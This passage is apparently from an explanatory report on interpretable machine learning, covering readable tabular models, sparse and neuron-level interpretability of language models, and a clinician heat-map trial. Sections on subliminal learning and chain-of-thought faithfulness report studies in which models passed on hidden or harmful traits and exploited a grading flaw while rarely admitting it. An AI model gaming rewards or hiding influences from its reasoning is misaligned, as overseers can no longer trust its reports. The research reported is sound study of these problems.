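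Noisy data also makes a flexible model more likely to fit accidents of the training set, so developers who check their models on new cases tend to choose a simpler type. A larger share of these simpler models is close to the best than among flexible models.

In the final step, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes the Rashomon set as a region in a space of possible models, with simple models scattered throughout. If the region is large enough, it must contain a simple model, just as a large enough circle drawn anywhere on graph paper must contain a point where two lines cross.

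The proof works only if the region is large and the simple models lie close enough together, and neither condition holds for every dataset. A simpler model can also still be too complex to follow. A polynomial of degree five is simpler than one of degree ten, but with 30 inputs nobody could follow either one.

Somebody also has to find the simple model. The three-rule list came from an algorithm called CORELS, which looks for the list that minimises

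share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least one training case in 100. Such problems are very hard in the worst case, but CORELS found the best possible list for the Broward County data in under a minute by proving that it could skip most candidates. Rudin warns that older methods, which add one condition at a time, might use 200 conditions when five would be enough. A developer who tries only those methods could wrongly conclude that readable models don't work.

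Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy must fall as interpretability rises, but her claim is mainly about tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as income or number of previous arrests. The brightness of one pixel, the air pressure at one instant of a recording or a single letter of a text is not meaningful on its own, so a model of images, sound or text has to build its own concepts from thousands of such inputs. People may have no words for those concepts. Models that write text raise the same problem on a larger scale. Rudin accepts that deep learning is far ahead on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but argues that developers can still make these models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy.

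*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* acknowledges that the argument is also weaker when there is less noise. People can nearly always tell a photograph of a dog from one of a cat, so a model that misses part of the pattern makes avoidable errors. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an exception, MNIST, a low-noise collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well.

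### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The best model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86. Logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results, scored 0.77. A team member had also trained a rule-based model on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

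The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk of death.

The network had presumably learned the same thing. The team could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower AUC.

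Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, or GAM. It has the form

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where log-odds means the logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. Each f is a curve for one input, and the computer learns its shape from the data. A doctor can look at the curve for age and read off how much being 80 adds to the total. To take made-up numbers, suppose b is −2.5, being 80 adds 1.0 and asthma adds −0.5. For an 80-year-old with asthma, the total is −2.0, a 12% chance of death. Without asthma, it is −1.5, or 18%. The team's most accurate version also included terms for selected pairs of inputs, which people can view as a coloured grid.

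On data from 14,199 patients, this version had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees. Logistic regression scored 0.843 this time, much better than in the 1990s, so the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. The model's charts plainly showed the asthma effect, as well as a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain, probably for a similar reason.

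Doctors can fix such a model by editing the curve, for instance by setting the contribution of asthma to zero. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less reliable, because the model could learn the same effect from other columns correlated with asthma.

Validation on new patients at the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the pattern held for them too. A model that used the pattern would have scored slightly better than one that didn't, which would count in the dangerous model's favour in a comparison of accuracy. Some of the accuracy a hospital loses by editing a readable model may therefore be accuracy it shouldn't want.

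The pneumonia data had only 46 inputs, so developers could have found the asthma effect even in a black box by switching each input in turn and recording how the output changed. They would have found it harder to discover an effect that appeared only in certain combinations, such as asthma in patients under 40 with a normal temperature. The readable model's chart showed the implausible effect, but people who knew how hospitals treated asthma had to explain why it seemed protective.

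Understanding a model can also help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. When the data was left unchanged, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models were simple ones built on meaningful inputs.

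### Measuring the accuracy cost

How much accuracy a model loses depends on how simple it has to be. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) frames this as a search for the lowest-error model whose complexity stays below a chosen limit. Tightening the limit can raise the lowest achievable error on the training data but never lower it. A three-rule list and a GAM with 57 curves both count as interpretable, but they may lose very different amounts of accuracy.

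In early work cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), David Hand found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets, which still left room for a noticeable loss. GAMs have since narrowed the gap. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared nine ways of building them with two black boxes on ten datasets, from fields including healthcare, criminal justice and finance. The best GAMs did about as well as the black boxes, and the average AUCs of the top four were within 0.2% of one another.

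Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, tuning each one over a total of 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. That rules out a general trade-off, but a black box could still be more accurate on a particular dataset. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither GAMs nor neural networks were consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, though their advantage shrank over time.

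Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, did find that simpler models were less accurate. Four types of black box had an average AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a GAM and 0.883 for a linear model. In 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case, the GAM would put about 100 in the wrong order and the black boxes about 83. They attribute the gap to effects that depend on several inputs at once. Their GAM had no terms for pairs of inputs, and adding them might have closed part of the gap. Only three of the eight datasets in these averages are medical. The others concern speech sounds, spam, chemicals and two kinds of wine.

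Selbæk and Hammer say their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's argument, partly because the explanations of the black boxes conveyed so much. They turned SHAP scores into one curve per input, added up the curves and used the total as a prediction, which had an AUC of 0.895, almost as high as the GAM's. An organisation could therefore keep the more accurate black box and still show people nearly as much as a GAM would. But the curves left about a fifth of the variation in the black boxes' own outputs unexplained, so people relying on them would sometimes get the wrong reason for an output. A GAM's curves are the model itself, so they match its outputs exactly.

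The best black box also changes as new models appear. Tabular foundation models are networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables. A user supplies a new table with known outcomes for some rows, and the network predicts the rest without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared these with older models on four benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, with the number of datasets in each benchmark in brackets. The explainable boosting machine is a modern type of GAM, and CatBoost is a black box made of many decision trees.

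| Model | CC-18 (69) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model, black box) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (black box) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine (readable) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression (readable) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

Averaged over all 386 comparisons, the explainable boosting machine was about one percentage point behind CatBoost but 3.5 points behind TabICLv2. Someone who compared it only with CatBoost would conclude that a readable model is almost as accurate as an unreadable one. However, the researchers trained the models on at most 1,600 rows, so the gap may differ on larger tables.

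The accuracy gap vanished in a heart-disease screening study with a much larger dataset, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). On a test set of 88,413 survey respondents, an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second to make all its predictions, while TabICL took 19 minutes. From Rudin's argument we would expect a tie here, since survey answers are meaningful variables and heart disease is a noisy outcome, though the larger dataset may also have helped the readable model.

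*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) shows how much the performance lost by using a readable model can vary between datasets and between types of readable model. It measures performance with macro F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and gives every class equal weight (1 is perfect). The paper tests XGBoost, another black box, which is made of decision trees, and its own network, XNNTab, which bases its output on short rules.

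| Dataset | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Car ratings | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |
| Forest type | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |

Logistic regression nearly matches XGBoost on credit risk, the noisiest and most consequential of these tasks. The car ratings follow fixed rules and contain no noise. Logistic regression does very badly on them, although its score is so low that the way the researchers coded the categories may be partly responsible. A decision tree does well because it can represent rules that combine several facts. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise notes that GAMs perform worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations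 of many inputs. The parity function is the extreme case, since none of its 20 inputs helps predict the output on its own.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), researchers built a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that used readable rules for 93.5% of the organs. On past cases, its average error, weighted by seriousness, was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's. The researchers call this difference modest, but a patient waiting for a transplant might disagree. A lender that gives up one percentage point of accuracy over ten million applications makes 100,000 more wrong decisions. Whether a readable model is worth the extra errors depends partly on how many errors people can catch and correct because they can read it, which these comparisons don't measure.

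Rudin suggests two rules that governments could adopt for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would still permit a black box in the kidney case, but the public could see how much accuracy it adds. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had found no high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

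An organisation would have to try several readable methods to comply in good faith. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually the most accurate at predicting a number. No method was consistently best at choosing between two classes, which is the task in most of the decisions discussed here, and the properties of a dataset did little to predict which method would be best. The study included no black boxes, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Its "interpretability tax" is the extra time needed to train the methods that search for especially simple models.

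### Readable models that people misread

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that a model can be transparent without being understood. They cite a study by Andrew Bell and colleagues in which people were asked to name a decision tree's most important input. People tended to pick the one at the top, which isn't always correct. For example, a tree might first split applicants by whether they are over 25, then base nearly all of its decisions on debt.

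Even a formula with two inputs can mislead. Bersimas and colleagues give the example of estimating a child's age from height and weight, both measured on a standardised scale:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight.

Heavier children in the data are older on average, but weight has a minus sign in the formula because, among children of the same height, the heavier ones tend to be younger. A reader could take the sign to mean that heavier children are younger overall. If this were a credit score with income and savings as the inputs, an applicant might similarly conclude that saving money had hurt their chances in general.

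Size can also make a model hard to understand. XNNTab's rules have at most three conditions each, but predicting the forest type of one patch of land involves 115 active rules on average. Predicting credit risk involves 19, still well above the seven or so items that people can keep in mind. Caruana and colleagues also built a GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched the best black box, with an AUC of 0.78, but it had nearly 4,000 inputs, each with its own chart, which is too many for a doctor to study.

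As Sokol and Vogt point out, someone interested in a single case can ignore most of a huge decision tree. But a developer looking for another pattern like the asthma effect has to check every branch.

Some models are readable only in their last step. Eisenberg and colleagues built one that stays within about one percentage point of TabICLv2. For each new case, the foundation model picks up to 400 similar past cases, and their model uses these to adjust a linear formula that makes the prediction. The formula shows how much each input added to the score. It doesn't show how the inputs affected the choice of similar cases, so an input with a weight of zero may still have changed the result. For example, a borrower's postcode could determine which past borrowers they are compared with, even if it doesn't appear in the formula.

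People also need to understand the data columns a model uses. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" score is too low. That explanation might be faithful to the model, but the applicant can't contest it without knowing what the bank measured. The team asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each column in two datasets, one on telephone customers and one on smoking. They then took the ten columns most useful for prediction and kept the five that people understood best. Accuracy remained high, but the team hasn't yet tested whether people understand the resulting explanations better.

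## Language models built to be readable, and models that explain themselves

Rule lists and generalised additive models work well on data in tables, but language models, now among the most widely used AI systems, work with text. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model writes its answer by predicting one token at a time.

On tabular data, readable models usually match other models' accuracy or fall short by a few percentage points. There is no similar figure for the most capable language models, because no one has built a readable model that matches them. The best evidence comes from small models that researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, designed to be readable.

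### Setting most connections to zero

Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain thousands of neurons. Each neuron does a simple calculation and outputs a number called its activation. Parameters called weights set how strongly one neuron's activation affects another's. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every neuron connects to thousands of others, so anyone tracing the source of an output soon has to follow much of the network.

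Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which effectively removes the connections between neurons that those weights control. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights. They kept fewer as training went on, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in 1,000. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), this left each neuron with only a few dozen connections.

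The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the model's "circuit", the smallest set of parts that could do the task on its own. The algorithm froze every other part at its average value, so those parts carried no information about the code being tested. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

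Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. In the reverse test, the team froze a task's circuit and left the rest of the model intact, and performance on that task collapsed.

### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and text that opens with a double mark must close with a double one. The sparse model's circuit for this task has two steps:

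1. In the first layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

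The whole circuit has 12 nodes (individual numbers that the model reads or computes) and nine connections, so a person could check it by hand.

Another circuit determines how many brackets the model uses to close a Python list. Lists open with a square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while two among 50 give 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, although nobody had examined their circuits.

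Developers looking for errors need this kind of explanation. It predicted a failure nobody had seen, much as the chart of the pneumonia model showed that the model would treat asthma as protective.

The team chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because they looked simple, and each still took about a day. The team also knew which task each circuit performed. The main parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine that matter, so a researcher might have found the circuit without knowing its task. The main parts of the list circuit have 283 connections, and minor parts that the description leaves out add another 1,217.

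### The price of a sparse model

When the total number of weights stayed the same, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and the model's predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions. A developer could therefore recover some of the lost ability by making the model bigger.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Some of this inefficiency comes from the training method and might be avoidable, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

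They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and GPT-3 had thousands of times as many. A year later, a review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still listed that limit as a challenge. Follow-up work has mostly studied small models more closely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret a substantial share of the non-zero weights one at a time, which isn't true of dense models.

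Another approach, which takes less compute, is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match a dense model's computations, together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They took code with an opening double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's activation for the type of mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for sparse circuits in a dense model without training a replacement.

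The approach might fail on harder tasks even with unlimited computing power. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

A circuit can do a task by itself even if the full model doesn't use that circuit for the task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from a research programme run by Anthropic, tested this on sparse models trained on simple stories. It mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although on one of its three tasks only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was small.

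The replication also included a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would have learned this from stories. Yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Because the search has so many parts to keep or freeze, it can assemble a mechanism that the model never had.

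Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", meaning Leo. The search for circuits used only sentences that named one man and one woman. In these sentences, a circuit gets the right answer whether it matches the first person's gender or picks the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people are men or both are women. The full model was right for 81% of those sentences, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. But many of the circuits from the search got nearly all of them wrong.

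The replication froze unused parts at zero instead of at their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. With averages, even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 100 nodes. The results are evidence against the search method more than against sparse training, but they show that a circuit can be small and look sensible without accurately explaining the model. Gao and colleagues' list circuit has better support, because it correctly predicted how the complete model would fail.

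Other explanation methods have the same weakness. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that heat maps, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that change a network's internal workings can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

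### Reading ordinary neurons

The case for sparse models assumes that dense ones are too tangled to understand, and in 2026 several researchers challenged that assumption. The tangle was usually explained by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence for superposition.

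Each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, has two "poles", because its positive and negative activations can mean different things. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

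Better tools and newer models explain part of the change, but the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a single job that grew, but a stricter judge might count two. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the 90% as the result of preliminary audits.

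Anthropic's research programme produced separate evidence in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responded both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushed the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

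A good description of a neuron should also predict its behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a newer Qwen model. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. One of the neurons responds to Colorado, for example, which a random passage will rarely mention. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

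### From a neuron to a decision

Suppose a bank used a language model to assess loan applications, and someone had accurately described every neuron in it. The bank would still have to work out which neurons mattered for a particular applicant and how they combined.

A language model may need very many neurons to process each token. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main part of their model and raise its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold, to nearly 290,000 of about 1.3 million neurons for each token.

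That figure covers everything the model needs to predict text in general, and a narrow behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) could control a model's behaviour on a grammar task with about 100 neurons. Recalling a fact seems to require a number in between. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

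A loan decision probably depends on more factors than a grammar rule does. It might resemble the made-up pattern of 1,000 weak clues, in which every clue is readable but no short list of them explains the result. Nobody has yet fully explained such a decision using descriptions of neurons.

A developer looking for a shortcut in a model's decisions could search for neurons that represent religion, for example, switch them off and see which decisions change. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained for the job. However, outsiders can't inspect the neurons of a model whose weights are secret, and testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside AI companies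 knows whether the findings apply to the companies' unpublished designs.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Even if developers check everything a network learned from, they may still need to examine the network itself to find out what it learned. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They filtered out anything except numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned owls.

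The trait can also affect the student's style. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that students of a teacher that favored cats began answers with "Purrfect!" In a more worrying result, Cloud and colleagues found that some students of teachers trained to give harmful answers began giving them too.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. An invented model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Its output for numbers is a + b, and its preference for owls is a.

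| | a (liking for owls) | b | a + b (output for numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Teacher, after learning to like owls | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Student, after copying the teacher's numbers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A different starting model | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The same model, after copying the teacher's numbers | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Training changes a and b equally because they affect the output for numbers equally. For the student that shares the teacher's starting point, training raises the output from 2 to 3, which also raises its liking for owls. For the other student, training lowers the output from 4 to 3, which also lowers its liking for owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for models with any number of weights. If the two models start with identical weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, one small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs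 can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

The effect of the number lists depends on the starting weights of the model trained on them. A student with different starting weights learns nothing about owls from them. Unlike an X-ray with a faint signal, the lists contain no message about owls that a sharper observer could read.

Later work suggests that the effect is less universal than it first seemed. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open Qwen model, and another team found it in Gemma. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The paper covers only open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it retrains models for customers.

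Researchers can sometimes detect a learned behaviour by examining the network, even when they can't see its source in the training data. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original to find those behind a newly learned behaviour. Their test cases included traits passed on through unrelated data, and the neurons they found helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. A company that trains a model on another model's output should therefore test the trained model, even if the data looks clean.

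### Stated reasons and real influences

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to give a refused applicant the explanation they want, in plain words and about their own case. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the reasoning can affect the decision, because the model uses it as input when it writes the answer. But it may not mention everything else that affected the decision.

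Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The team also trained a model in six settings where it could score highly by exploiting a flaw in the marking. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

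Those models are now old, and rates vary with the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests reasoning models again, describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models that don't reason at length before answering. That comparison used only one kind of hint, which suggested the answer the user favoured. *Lie to Me* also describes work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", or how easily someone reading the text can spot what matters. A chain of thought may omit the key factor even if it contains nothing false.

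*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. For example, a student who overhears that the answer is C might find a good argument for C and write it down without mentioning the tip. That argument may still be what convinced them. The paper reports hint tests on small Llama and Gemma models, with other measures of faithfulness applied to the reasoning that failed. For some models, more than half of this reasoning counted as faithful by the other measures. When the models could write more, the share of reasoning that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings, so part of the problem may be lack of space.

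How much an omission matters depends on the reader. A developer who monitors thousands of chains of thought for signs of deception can benefit even if many of them leave something out. OpenAI considers current chains of thought informative for this purpose, but calls relying on them entirely "a brittle strategy" that could stop working. The refused applicant, however, can be harmed by a single omission. If their surname influenced the model's decision but its explanation covers only their debts, they lack the fact they needed for an appeal, even if everything in the explanation is sound.

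Some omissions from a model's explanations may be unavoidable. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a language model can put some of its internal representations into words and use them in flexible reasoning, but that much more of its processing is automatic. If a surname affected a loan decision only through automatic processing, the model might be unable to report it. Their method also revealed some reasoning that the model could have put into words but that didn't appear in its output.

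A lender can test the reasons a model gives. If the stated reason is the applicant's debts, the lender can lower the debts in the application, run the model several more times and see whether the decision changes. The lender can test the applicant's surname the same way, but only if someone suspects it affected the decision, since it isn't among the stated reasons.

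## Heat maps shown to clinicians: whether explanations after the fact help

A heat map is supposed to alert people to a possible hidden influence on a model's output. If a model that looks for pneumonia is relying on the patient's bones, the map should colour the bones, and the doctor should then distrust the diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged this hope by asking developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

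Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at Michigan tested whether clinicians can do this. Their randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2023.

### Good and biased models, with and without maps

The study covered 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. In an online survey, they read up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or more than one of these.

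Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. In six others, a model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. By random assignment, 226 clinicians also saw a heat map whenever a score was above 50, and 231 saw only the scores. (In the ninth case, advice came from an imaginary colleague.)

Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, and each of the other three used a model that the team had deliberately biased about one diagnosis. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, one biased model gave a high score for heart failure to every patient with a body-mass index of 30 or more. Another gave a high score for pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over, and the third gave a high score for COPD whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

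| Model | Heat map | Accuracy | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.0% | |
| Standard | No | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Yes | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | No | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Yes | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain (the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). The study gives no good evidence that the heat maps helped, but a useful effect is still possible, since 7.2 points would be nearly two-thirds of the loss.

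Each biased model was wrong about only one of the three diagnoses, so the harm was probably concentrated there. If the whole loss fell on that diagnosis, accuracy on it dropped by about 34 points. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear of it, which means clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have.

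Someone who knew how to read the maps could see the bias in them. For the pneumonia version, the team trained a model to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia detector. In an example the University of Michigan published, the map highlights the collarbones, other chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Jabbour told an interviewer that the team had meant the maps to be obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice.

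But a clinician who noticed the bones may also have needed to realise that the model was estimating age, or at least that its score was worthless for this patient. The image filter would have been even harder to spot because it isn't confined to one part of the X-ray. The participants were also fairly young (median age 34) and took part through a web survey. Radiologists might have understood the maps better.

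### How the colours are computed

The simplest heat map colours each pixel by its gradient, or how steeply the output rises as the pixel gets brighter. Take an image with only two pixels, of brightness x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the model

score = 0.2x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1.1.

The gradient is 0.2 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the second gets the hotter colour. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness, which gives 0.6 and 0.5, so the first pixel gets the hotter colour.

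Integrated Gradients measures each pixel's contribution relative to a baseline image. For models more complicated than this one, it averages the gradient at many points between the baseline and the real image. With a black baseline, the contributions here are again 0.6 and 0.5. With a grey baseline where both pixels have brightness 2, they are 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2 and 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5, so the second pixel now counts against the diagnosis.

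All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things about the same model, and a doctor looking at the colours can't tell which one is shown. The problem also arises with real networks. *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues, 2026) notes that different methods can produce very different maps for the same prediction.

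Jabbour's team used Grad-CAM, which works on a late layer of the network. The layer contains many channels, each a coarse grid showing how strongly a learned visual feature appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight, the average gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to that channel. It then adds up the weighted channels region by region and sets negative totals to zero, so regions that count against the diagnosis stay uncoloured.

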